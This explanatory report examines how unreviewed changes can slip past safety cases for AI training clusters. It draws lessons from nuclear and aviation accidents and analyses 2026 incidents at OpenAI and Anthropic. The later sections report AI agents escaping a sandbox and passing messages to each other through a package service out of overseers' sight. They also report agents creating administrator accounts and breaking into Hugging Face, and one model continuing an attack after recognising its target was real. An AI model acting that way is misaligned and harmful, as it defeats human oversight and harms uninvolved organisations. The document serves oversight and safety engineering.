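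According to Infocom, Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a passage an overall probability of e⁻⁶⁰⁰. If one divides it into 300 tokens, its perplexity is e², or about 7.4. If the other divides it into 400, its perplexity is e¹·⁵, or about 4.5, even though both predict the passage equally well. Developers could avoid this particular problem by measuring the error per character instead.

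Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which is a serious weakness for a cluster that runs reinforcement learning. For example, the hypothetical checkpoint that scored 72 on the hacking tests might predict ordinary text no better than the one before it. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, and those would have to detect such a checkpoint.

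Infocom adds that outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. OpenAI argues for common standards because caution currently puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. According to Anews, it cited its own pause in September as an example.

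### Would a new network rule trigger any of them?

In the invented cluster, a looser network rule let data-processing jobs contact a supplier's public website for one week. Both nuclear methods and the FDA-style plan would require approval before this change, but the AI laws and company frameworks mostly would not.

| Text | Main unit | Would the network rule trigger a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|
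| EU code of practice | A model, including its versions | Possibly, if it undermines the justification in a Model Report |
| Commission guidelines | A model and its provider | No: the rule adds no training compute |
| SB 53 | A frontier model at release | No new transparency report; a later summary on internal use might mention it |
| RAISE Act | A frontier model at release | No: the developer is not releasing a model |
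| OpenAI's frameworks | A model and how people use it | Possibly, if OpenAI recognises a material change in risk |
| Anthropic's version 3 | The models in a periodic report | Not immediately; the next report might discuss it |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A model and its later versions | No, unless a model's capabilities change |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | A model at a capability threshold | No: the model has crossed no threshold |

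The strongest argument for a new assessment comes from the EU code. It lists poor infrastructure security, access to tools and interactions with other models as possible sources of risk, and its security duties cover physical infrastructure as well as models. If the justification for a released model relied on the cluster being closed, the developer would have to list opening the cluster among the conditions that would undermine that justification. Opening the route would then require the developer to update the Model Report.

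Developers can also write one Model Report for several models if they can't explain the assessment of one without referring to the others. This might suit a group of models that grade each other's training on the same cluster. But the report would still be about those models, so a job that runs no model could change the cluster's network without appearing in the report.

The code also requires signatories to review their whole safety framework every 12 months, or earlier if they have reasonable grounds to believe that it is no longer adequate. Those grounds include safeguards becoming materially less effective, and a material change to model development that could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable. Opening a cluster to the internet could qualify on either ground. A developer could more easily dismiss a week-long exception for a few data-processing jobs as too small, even if one of those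 jobs could carry data for a dangerous model.

Among its protections against insider threats, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists sandboxes with "restricted egress by default", meaning that a job normally can't send traffic out. But the framework doesn't require anyone to reconsider the model's risk assessment every time an engineer makes an exception to that default, though the exception might receive a security review under some other procedure.

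In the US, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI treated the cluster itself as a unit, requiring owners to report the existence, location and total computing power of large clusters. The requirement initially applied to clusters in one data centre, with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. Reaching that threshold would have taken 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

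Even that rule would not have applied to the hypothetical change. At the same speed per chip, the cluster would still have been far below the threshold after growing from 10,000 chips to 12,000, and the threshold was based on size, not on the rules that governed each job. The owner of a cluster above the threshold would have had to report its computing power, but could have opened a route from the cluster to the internet the next day without changing any figure in the report.

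## Can compliance across the cluster hide an unreviewed change to one component?

Compliance across the cluster can hide an unreviewed change to one component if the operator measures compliance as an average or a percentage. Suppose a cluster runs 200 workloads, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a serious breach in any month, and the operator's limit for the average is 0.5 per cent. An engineer then changes one workload without a review, which raises its monthly chance of a breach to 20 per cent. The average rises to only about 0.2 per cent, so the cluster is still within the limit.

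| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk per workload | 0.1% | About 0.2% |
| Workloads that comply | 100% | 99.5% |
| Expected breaches per month | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance of at least one breach in a month | About 18% | About 34% |

The last row assumes that breaches are independent. If workload i has risk pᵢ, the chance of at least one breach is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₀₀). This is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ before the change and 1 − 0.999¹⁹⁹ × 0.8 after it.

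The chance of a breach nearly doubles, but the average risk per workload stays below half its limit. The changed workload would need a risk of about 80 per cent to push the average up to 0.5 per cent. In a cluster of 1,000 workloads, the same change would raise the average even less, from 0.1 per cent to 0.12 per cent. The limit also allows a lot of risk, since 200 workloads at exactly 0.5 per cent each would have a 63 per cent chance each month of at least one breach.

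The table assumes that somebody knows about the 20 per cent, which is generous to the operator. Operators usually estimate a workload's risk when they review it. If nobody reviews the change, the old estimate stays on file, and the dashboard shows an average of 0.1 per cent and full compliance. Counting incidents would not correct this quickly, since the changed cluster still has a 66 per cent chance of no breach in a month and a 28 per cent chance of none in three.

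The NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, which advises nuclear plant operators on using risk estimates to justify changes, calls this gap "completeness uncertainty". It arises from contributions to risk that nobody has analysed, so its size is difficult or impossible to determine.

Developers' public statements can combine claims about most deployments with claims about every deployment of a certain kind. OpenAI says it monitors frontier models across "most" deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. One unmonitored internal deployment with tools would make the claim about internal deployments false, but the claim about "most" settings could still be true if dozens were unmonitored.

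### Risk after a hidden failure

Averages can also mix ordinary conditions with rare dangerous ones. Suppose a job can cause a breach only if its sandbox has a flaw the model can exploit and its monitor has silently stopped working. If these conditions are independent and have probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the job's average risk is 1 in 100,000. But once the monitor has stopped, the risk is 1 in 100 until somebody notices.

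The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, makes the same distinction. Its *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Transport Airplane and Engine Issue Area* (2006) defines "specific risk" as the risk to an aeroplane under certain conditions, such as after a latent failure (one that nobody detects when it happens).

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) introduced a rule for catastrophes caused by two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. Manufacturers have to limit both the chance that such a hidden failure exists and the chance of a catastrophe once one does. Under the old rules, the agency could certify an aeroplane on which a hidden failure and one other would cause a catastrophe.

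For a related requirement, the FAA lets manufacturers assume that the hidden failure has already happened and show that the aeroplane still meets its safety targets. A cluster operator could likewise assume that one workload already has an unreviewed change, and check whether the remaining safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. In the example, the chance of a breach would then be 1 in 100, which may be too high.

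### Requiring every component to comply

An operator could stop using a percentage and count the cluster as compliant only if every component is. One failure among 200 workloads would then fail the cluster, or at least stop the workload responsible. This rule suits claims like "no job can reach the internet", which a single exception makes false.

The rule still depends on the records, because a compliance check often compares a component's record with what the safety case permits. Suppose a job's record lists an approved version of the sandbox, but after a fault an engineer restored the host from a backup with an earlier version. The dashboard still shows 200 out of 200 jobs as compliant because the record hasn't changed, even though one job is running in a sandbox that the safety case does not cover.

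The NRC presumes that a plant matches its approved design before the operator proposes a change. It recognises that this can be wrong, either because the plant has departed from its approved basis or because new information shows that the basis itself is deficient. On a cluster, comparing the running sandbox with the record would reveal the old version, but it would not reveal a flaw in the approved version, because the sandbox would match the record.

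A component can also be missing from the list. If the operator counts only workloads, the calculation would omit the software mirror that fetched packages from the internet for the first invented cluster. All the workloads could comply while using that mirror.

Applying the rule to everything would leave the cluster out of compliance most of the time. If each of the 200 workloads independently has a 1 per cent chance of a minor paperwork fault, all of them will be in order only about 13 per cent of the time. Managers would probably start to sign waivers without reading them. The rule works better if the operator reserves it for conditions that could make a safety claim false.

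### When the proposer calls a change minor

Material changes can reach the cluster without a review even when everybody follows the procedure, because the person who proposes a change often classifies it. Suppose engineers make 1,000 changes a month, 2 per cent of them are material, and proposers mistake 10 per cent of the material ones for minor:

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 2

On average, two material changes a month would then go into use unreviewed. If the proposers classified everything else correctly, the operator could report that 99.8 per cent of changes received the right treatment. If the mistakes are independent, only about one month in eight would pass without a missed change. Missed changes stay in place until someone finds or reverses them, so 24 could accumulate in a year.

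Not all of these changes would be as harmful as the one that gave a workload a 20 per cent risk. But if two changes in the same month each gave a different workload that risk, the 200-workload cluster's chance of a breach would be about 48 per cent.

Proposers are most likely to miss material changes that look routine. An engineer might delete fields from log entries to save storage without knowing that the monitor relies on one of them. The engineer would have no reason to describe this as a change to monitoring, and a second person who read only the description would probably agree that the change was minor.

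Incentives make the problem worse because a full review may delay the proposer's work by a week, whereas the risk from skipping it falls on everyone who uses the cluster and on people outside it. Even an honest proposer who is busy can settle a doubt by choosing the more convenient answer.

The NRC applies its numerical risk limits more strictly when operators approve their own changes than when it makes the decision itself. The limits are deliberately "blurry" when the regulator decides, because the risk estimates are approximate and the operator may have other good arguments. An operator approving its own change cannot treat a limit as met if the estimated risk exceeds it, but may send the case to the regulator. A cluster could adopt the same rule, letting engineers approve changes below a stated limit but not argue for exceptions above it. This would prevent some generous interpretations,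 but it would not have stopped the engineer who deleted the log field, because that engineer would have estimated the added risk as zero.

### Small increases that add up

Reviewers can also assess each change correctly and still miss the combined effect. Suppose each of twenty changes to the shared sandbox raises the risk of every workload by 5 per cent of its current value. Each increase is small, but together they multiply the risk by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65.

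In the 200-workload cluster, each workload's monthly risk would rise from 0.1 per cent to about 0.27 per cent. If the operator applied its 0.5 per cent limit to each workload, all 200 would still comply. Yet the chance of at least one breach would rise from 18 per cent to about 41 per cent, which is higher than in the example with a single dangerous workload. The workloads would not exceed the limit until the thirty-third change.

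Fixed limits on the size of each change leave the same gap. The NRC treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year as very small, and will consider the change even if the operator has not calculated the plant's total. For increases between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the operator has to show that the total is below 10⁻⁴. Increases above 10⁻⁵ are normally too large to consider. A hundred changes that each add 9 × 10⁻⁷ would each count as very small, but together they would add 9 × 10⁻⁵, nearly as much as the 10⁻⁴ guideline for the whole plant.

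The NRC therefore wants operators to consider each application in light of earlier ones. If the plant's risk model does not yet include an approved or pending change, the operator should list that change's estimated effect, the arguments for it and any compensatory measures. Listing the measures helps show when two changes rely on the same one. For example, one team might justify a weaker alert system by promising that the on-call engineer will read the transcripts, and another might justify a looser sandbox with the same promise. Each promise may be realistic on its own, but the engineer might not have time to keep both.

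This list covers only changes that the operator has submitted to the regulator, and would omit any change that a screener wrongly dismissed. A cluster's running total would have the same weakness if it included only reviewed changes, so there should be a brief record of what even minor changes altered.

### One service, every workload

A compliance percentage usually gives each component equal weight. If the operator adds ten shared services to its list of 200 workloads, an unreviewed change to one service leaves 209 of 210 components compliant, or 99.5 per cent. An unreviewed change to a small data-processing job would produce the same figure, even though the change to the service might affect all 200 workloads.

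A single setting in OpenAI's Control Room can affect how quickly every job stops. Raj attributes its 35-second delay to a caching layer, which handles the large volume of requests for model output. Suppose an engineer reduced the load by making the cache keep each authorisation for ten minutes. Every job could then continue for about ten minutes after a stop order, even though nobody had changed any of the jobs. OpenAI designed Control Room to "fail closed", so that all requests for model output are refused if the service becomes unavailable, but this doesn't protect against a cache that keeps returning old authorisations.

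When many workloads rely on one service, their breaches are not independent. Suppose the only danger to 200 workloads is a flaw in a shared service, with a 0.1 per cent chance each month of causing a breach in all of them. The average risk per workload is 0.1 per cent a month and the expected number of breaches is 0.2, the same as if each workload had an independent 0.1 per cent risk. But the chance of any breach is 0.1 per cent rather than 18 per cent, and a breach would affect all 200 workloads. An operator that looks only at the average cannot tell this cluster from one with occasional, isolated breaches, although the two would need very different emergency plans.

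Backups also protect less when they depend on the same component. Suppose a sandbox and a network perimeter each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If both take their rules from one configuration service, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling them together, that chance rises to about 11 in 10,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the service, so making the sandbox twice as reliable would barely help.

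Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The NRC lists installation errors, accidental human actions, extreme conditions and poor maintenance among the possible causes. It recommends diversity as a defence, such as using equipment that performs the same function but works on different principles or comes from different manufacturers. Two copies of the same monitor protect against a broken host but probably share the same blind spots. A monitor that reads transcripts and another that watches network traffic might fail for different reasons.

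FAA guidance defines a "single failure" to include any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. By that definition, the sandbox and the perimeter would count as one barrier until the cluster's engineers had shown that no shared service could disable both. Small errors in shared infrastructure do matter in practice. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the flaw behind OpenAI's September breach was a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses.

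### Evidence about an earlier cluster

A component may have a complete and accurate record that includes a passed test, and still lack evidence that it is safe now. Suppose all 200 workloads passed a test of their monitors in March, and 60 of them switched to a new model in April. A dashboard that counts passed tests would still show 100 per cent, but one that counts only tests on the model now in use would show 70 per cent.

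Old tests can also miss new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. Repeating the old tests on the new model would have produced more recent evidence but might not have revealed the problem.

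The same caution applies to monitoring. Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face hack through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the expanded system would have caught those agents, but weaker evidence that it would catch a later model.

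Evidence can become outdated even if nobody changes the cluster. A network scan from January may have covered every attack the testers knew about, but if someone publishes a new attack in February, the scan supports the claim less well. Change control alone would not flag this, because there is no change to review.

Feakins and colleagues connect these problems to an older complaint in safety engineering. In 2008, Tim Kelly, who developed the modular approach to safety cases, criticised "safety case shelf-ware", documents that people write and then leave on a shelf. A related criticism is "paper safety", where the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors already believed. A high compliance percentage could encourage both if staff reach it by attaching documents to workloads, because an old document counts as much as a new one.

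The NRC wants operators to have procedures for corrective action when the assumptions or information behind an earlier decision change or turn out to be wrong. To do this on a cluster, the operator needs to know which decisions relied on which evidence. Each test result should therefore list the model, monitor and configuration used. When one of these changes, staff can find the affected claims and decide whether the old result still applies.

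### Why use cluster-wide figures at all?

Reviewing every change in detail instead would be expensive. At four hours per change, reviewing 1,000 changes a month would take 4,000 hours, or the full working time of about 25 reviewers. Some reviews would also need new tests, which use chips that researchers want for other work.

Reviewing more changes may increase the number of dangerous ones that get through. In the screening example, proposers sent 18 of the 20 material changes to reviewers and missed two. If reviewers recognise the danger in 95 per cent of the changes they receive, they miss another 0.9 on average, so about 2.9 get through each month. If reviewers instead receive all 1,000 changes, of which 980 are harmless, they may become less careful. If they catch only 80 per cent of the material changes, four get through each month. Reviewing everything is better only if reviewers still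 catch more than about 85 per cent. These percentages are invented, but anyone who wants to review every change should have some reason to think that reviewers can stay attentive.

Cluster-wide figures take less work to produce than individual reviews, and they can show trends those reviews miss. Suppose the number of blocked attempts to reach the internet rises from three to eight per 1,000 jobs over three months. Each attempt might look like an ordinary mistake to the person reviewing that job, but the increase suggests that the models or their training tasks have changed. In the opening example, an average that doubled in a month would also deserve an investigation, even though it was still below the limit. But the figures can only show a change if the operator measures something that responds to it, such as blocked attempts, rather than averaging old estimates.

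Some parts of the envelope argument also need a cluster-wide figure, such as the limit on the total data leaving the cluster.

Developers already use checks that take few resources to decide where to spend more effort. According to Business Today, OpenAI's monitoring starts with probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents can read a full transcript before deciding whether a person needs to intervene. It would be sensible to review changes the same way, with automatic checks on all of them and human review of the few that look unusual. This would work only as well as the automatic checks, because nobody would investigate a change they fail to flag.

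Even automated monitoring uses compute, which gives an operator a reason to monitor selectively. OpenAI's 20 per cent overhead applies only to the inference compute it monitors, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say how much of its total compute that is. If OpenAI monitored half of its inference compute, the overhead would be 10 per cent of its total inference compute. A coverage percentage helps manage the choice of how much to monitor, provided the operator also lists the jobs left out.

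### What to report beside the average

Cluster operators can keep their cluster-wide figures if they also report the details that those figures hide. The NRC similarly asks plant operators who propose a change to describe its effect on the most significant accident sequences, such as those that contribute more than 5 per cent of the plant's risk, to show that the change does not create "risk outliers" or make existing ones worse. If the 200 workloads were equally risky, each would contribute 0.5 per cent, so the same test would pick out the changed workload.

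| Cluster-wide figure | What to report beside it | What it would show in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | The highest single risk, and each workload that contributes more than 5 per cent of the total | One workload has a 20 per cent risk and contributes half the total |
| Percentage of components that comply | The name of each component that does not, and the number of workloads that depend on it | The unreviewed service could affect all 200 workloads |
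| Risk added by the latest change | The total increase since the original approval | An increase of about 165 per cent after twenty small changes |
| Percentage of workloads with a passed test | The percentage whose test used the current model and configuration | 70 per cent, where the dashboard shows 100 |
| Percentage of changes classified correctly | The number of material changes among those that proposers called minor | Two a month |

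The highest risk needs its own entry because other statistics can miss it. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) recommends that the FAA's method for assessing risks in aircraft already in service report uncertainty measures, such as confidence intervals and percentiles, alongside averages. These help a decision-maker see how far to trust an estimate. But even the 99th percentile of risk across the 200 workloads would be 0.1 per cent, because only one workload has a higher risk.

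The operator should take the table's numbers from the running cluster where it can, and count a component as non-compliant if its state is unknown. The people who proposed the changes believed they were minor, so someone else has to check a sample of those changes to fill in the last row.

If one workload exceeds its own limit, the operator should pause it until someone has reviewed the change, even if the other 199 are well below theirs and the cluster's average is good. If the component that exceeds its limit is a service that every workload uses, the operator may have to pause the whole cluster.

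## Have unreviewed changes slipped through approved systems before?

Unreviewed changes have contributed to fatal accidents in approved systems, but some failures that people blame on them had other causes. A design can already contain an error when it is approved, or the approval can rest on an assumption that nobody tested. A cluster operator needs to distinguish these problems from unreviewed changes, because stricter screening of changes does not address flaws that were there from the start.

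### San Onofre's replacement steam generators

The San Onofre nuclear plant in California had two working reactors, each with two steam generators. In a steam generator, hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water around them. The operator, Southern California Edison, bought replacement generators from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and installed them in Unit 2 in January 2010 and in Unit 3 a year later.

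Edison itself classified the change under 10 CFR 50.59. It concluded that it needed the NRC's approval for some new technical specifications, such as the criteria for inspecting and repairing tubes, but that it could install the generators without a licence amendment. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), 53 of the 65 American plants with steam generators had replaced them under the same rule since 1989, and only six had obtained an amendment first.

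On 31 January 2012 one of Unit 3's new steam generators began to leak. Edison estimated the dose to a member of the public at only 0.00005 millirem, against an annual limit of 100 (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015, *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*). But it then found that more than 100 tubes had worn by rubbing against each other, although the generators were only a year old. In June 2013 Edison announced that it would retire both reactors.

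The cause was a design error. The designers had underestimated how severe conditions inside the generators would be, and the flow made the tubes vibrate into one another. Nobody at Edison had recognised the error, so the company's evaluation did not consider it. Dapas and colleagues, all senior NRC managers, point out that engineers are supposed to use 10 CFR 50.59 only to decide whether the NRC must approve a change, after they have verified the design. The NRC cited Edison for failing to verify the design. It rated the safety significance as low to moderate for Unit 3 and very low for Unit 2, which had not leaked.

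People disagreed for years about whether Edison should have asked for permission. According to the NRC, Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued in June 2012 that Edison had broken the rule. The Inspector General's office took up the question after members of Congress and public interest groups raised it, and NRC officials gave conflicting answers:

- The leader of the team that investigated the leak said that Edison had not needed an amendment, but allowed that the team had looked only at a sample and could have missed something.
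- The acting director of the NRC's reactor office said he could not tell, because the records might have gaps.
- A former deputy head of the regional office said that Edison should have requested an amendment. He thought the design was fundamentally flawed and that the NRC would not have approved it.

Part of the difficulty was that Edison's paperwork was incomplete. In its screening, the company had not mentioned changes to at least 14 methods of analysis in the plant's safety report. An NRC inspector had examined the package in 2009, as one of 35 items in a sample, but did not notice its weaknesses.

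Another dispute was over Edison's switch from one computer program to another for some of its analysis. The rule allows a new method if the NRC has approved it for the "intended" application. The investigators decided that the switch would not have needed approval, because the NRC had approved the new program for "similar" applications at other plants. The Inspector General's office objected that this did not match the rule's wording. In 2015 Dapas and colleagues sided with the investigators and found the rule adequate even for large and complex components.

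The former deputy did not explain how an NRC review would have found the flaw. Specialists might have noticed it if they had recalculated the flow around the tubes, but if they had accepted the designers' figures, Edison would have received a licence amendment and the tubes would still have leaked. San Onofre is therefore mainly a case of an error in a new component's original design. Edison reviewed the change, though incompletely, and that kind of review is not meant to find such errors.

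During the inquiry, NRC staff also noticed that Edison had made many changes to the steam generators over 25 years without recording them in the safety report, which served as the baseline. The agency was slow to check operators' updates to such reports, too. Of 21 recent updates, its project managers had reviewed five within the required 90 days and nine only after more than a year.

A sentence in the industry's guidance made drift easier. An operator could read it as permission to compare a new analysis with the previous revision of the same method, even if the safety report specified an earlier revision. Edison had quoted the sentence in its evaluation. NRC staff did not think it had caused the shortcomings they found, but they decided to correct it. An engineer working on an AI cluster could make the same mistake by comparing a monitor's new threshold only with last month's.

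### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX has a flight-control function called MCAS, which automatically pushes the nose down when a sensor indicates it is too high. Boeing's early safety assessment assumed that MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

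The extension also removed a safeguard. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the first version acted only if a second kind of sensor detected high g-forces. A faulty reading from a single sensor could activate the final version. In October 2018 and March 2019, such readings repeatedly set off MCAS on two airliners. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing kept the hazard rating it had given the weaker version. That rating relied on pilots recognising a false activation and countering it within seconds, which is harder when the aircraft pitches down faster and the function keeps reactivating. Boeing's staff could make many such judgements themselves because the FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers.

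*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international panel called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined the plane's certification. The panel said delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is adequately involved, as quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*. But on the MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. Those engineers could not easily have found out from the paperwork. According to Reuters, the international panel found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a "complete and integrated function" in the certification documents sent to the FAA.

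Of the older cases, this is the closest to an unreviewed change. The approval relied on an assessment of a weaker version of the function, and the regulator's engineers didn't know they needed to reopen that assessment. Boeing's engineers had made the change deliberately, though, and test pilots had flown it. The assumption about pilots was also poor from the beginning, and stricter screening of changes might not have corrected it.

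Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement among the safety issues it considered before letting the aircraft return to service. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the nose rises too high.

The equivalent in an AI cluster would be a team approving a tool to read files and later letting it edit them. Reviewers might see the tool on the approved list and not realise that it can now edit files.

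### The RAF Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led the government's independent inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He later summarised the accident in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), writing that leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe.

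The hazard had built up over about 20 years. The original design of the late 1960s included a duct that carried hot air between engines, so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. JPT's *Risk management* describes this duct as a serious fire hazard by itself. Around 1979 engineers connected it to a new cooling system, so hot air flowed through it for more of each flight. Around 1989 they fitted permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling, which meant fuel could overflow and run down towards the duct.

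The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the whole fleet, which was meant to identify such dangers. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases between 2001 and 2004, and the ministry's Nimrod team completed the third in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. These organisations classified the hazards among themselves. The ministry accepted the result even though BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified.

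Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that competent authors would have identified the fire risks from the duct and the refuelling equipment, and that the aircraft would then not have been lost. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes him blaming a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

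Those 30 years were weaker evidence than they seemed. During the first two decades the aircraft did not have its permanent refuelling equipment, so those flights provided little evidence about the combination that caused the fire. According to JPT, the RAF also used its Nimrods more heavily in the 1990s and 2000s, when they flew over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. A hazard that depends on refuelling in the air is more likely to cause an accident when crews refuel more often.

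The Nimrod therefore had an original error, which two later modifications made worse. Unlike on the MAX, the changes came long before the safety case, so nobody slipped them past an approved argument. The safety case used the modified aircraft as its baseline without a proper examination of what earlier engineers had done to it.

An AI developer could easily do the same when it writes its first safety case for a cluster that has run for years. Suppose engineers once opened a network port for an experiment that has since ended. If the developer copies the current settings into the baseline, the open port becomes part of the approved configuration. A screener who later compares the cluster with its baseline will find no difference.

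The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations addressed to it. In the *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's plans for an independent military airworthiness authority, a new structure of personal responsibility and a new approach to safety cases.

### OpenAI's July incident

The evidence on the AI incidents of 2026 comes mainly from the companies. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on its July incident, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the two organisations to look only at 7 to 13 July. Several important decisions came before that period.

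OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. To measure their full ability, it ran them without some of the usual safeguards and relied on a sandbox to contain them. The sandbox gave agents access to an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents misused this service to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet, and some eventually broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the following sequence of warnings and decisions.

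| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team noticed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a cyber evaluation that was using the package service to communicate and move through the network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
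| 5 to 6 July | The package service had failed, and there were signs that agents had taken administrator-level control of it | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restricted what agents could request |
| 7 July | No new warning reported | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 19 to 20 July | Another alert, followed by evidence of a link to the Hugging Face attack | Staff stopped the evaluation and cut research jobs off from the package service |

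Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the June alert. By then, staff had direct evidence that jobs were not isolated from each other. Any claim in a safety case for the cluster that relied on isolation should then have counted as unsupported, even though no engineer had changed anything.

The package service was flawed from the start, and neither its developer nor OpenAI knew about the flaws that agents exploited. Unlike the software mirror in the invented example, the service was part of the sandbox's intended design, so reviewing every later change would not have exposed these flaws.

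OpenAI also relied on several assumptions that proved false. It says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tested and validated the sandbox, but those tests evidently did not cover a large group of agents that pooled their discoveries. OpenAI had in effect assumed that an agent with a hopeless task would give up, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898 in the evaluation, that no model had ever solved.

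Monitoring had a similar gap. Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its frontier RL runs and a "significant majority" of internal coding agent use, but none of those monitors ran on the evaluations in the incident.

Resuming the evaluations is the most likely example of a change made without the review it needed. Staff had repaired the known weaknesses in the package service, but leaders did not yet understand what the agents' communication meant. By the next day, agents had found another way to use the service as a message board and had regained access to the internet. It is unclear who approved the restart, whether they had a written safety argument to compare it with, or whether anyone separately reviewed the new research model before it joined the evaluation.

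The agents also changed the cluster themselves. During the response, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. These changes were material, and no person had proposed any of them.

In its technical report, OpenAI warns that gaps can come from "the combination of several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks". This fits an accumulation of unreviewed changes, but OpenAI does not say that such a combination caused the July incident.

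### Anthropic's open route to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs reviewed, models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident happened in April.

The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in a closed environment run by Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic with evaluations. A misconfiguration had left machines in that environment connected to the internet. Neither company knew, and Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between them. It acknowledges that checking every access path beforehand could have exposed the problem.

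This is an untested assumption. Anthropic does not say when or how the faulty setting arose, so it could have been an original error or an unreviewed change. If the machines had always been online, somebody designed or built the environment wrongly. If somebody connected them later, a comparison with the earlier configuration might have revealed the change.

The assumption did more damage because Anthropic repeated it to the models. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, so they initially treated real companies as parts of the exercise. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that a target was real. Mythos 5 considered that possibility but dismissed it, while an unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic cautions against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents, but a developer can't treat a model's judgement as an independent safeguard if the model's instructions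 contain the same mistake as the safety case.

The six runs made up about 0.004 per cent of those Anthropic reviewed, too few to show up in an overall figure. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions, so waiting for complaints would not have revealed them either.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It regards them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has promised more thorough checks on its suppliers, and was discussing an independent review with METR. In modular safety case terms, one company relied on a guarantee that the other did not know it had to provide.

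### OpenAI's September misconfiguration

On 20 September, a model in training reached the live internet through the mistake in OpenAI's DNS settings. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluations came 12 days after they restarted. Monitoring had greatly improved by September, but the claim that the model could not reach the internet was false in both cases.

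It is unclear how the setting came to be wrong. An engineer may have edited a correct setting without a review, or reviewers may have approved the edit and missed its effect. The setting could also have been wrong since OpenAI tightened its network after the July incident. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the date of the last edit, the configuration that OpenAI had approved, and the record of any review. Without them, the incident does not prove that an unreviewed change can defeat an approved cluster.

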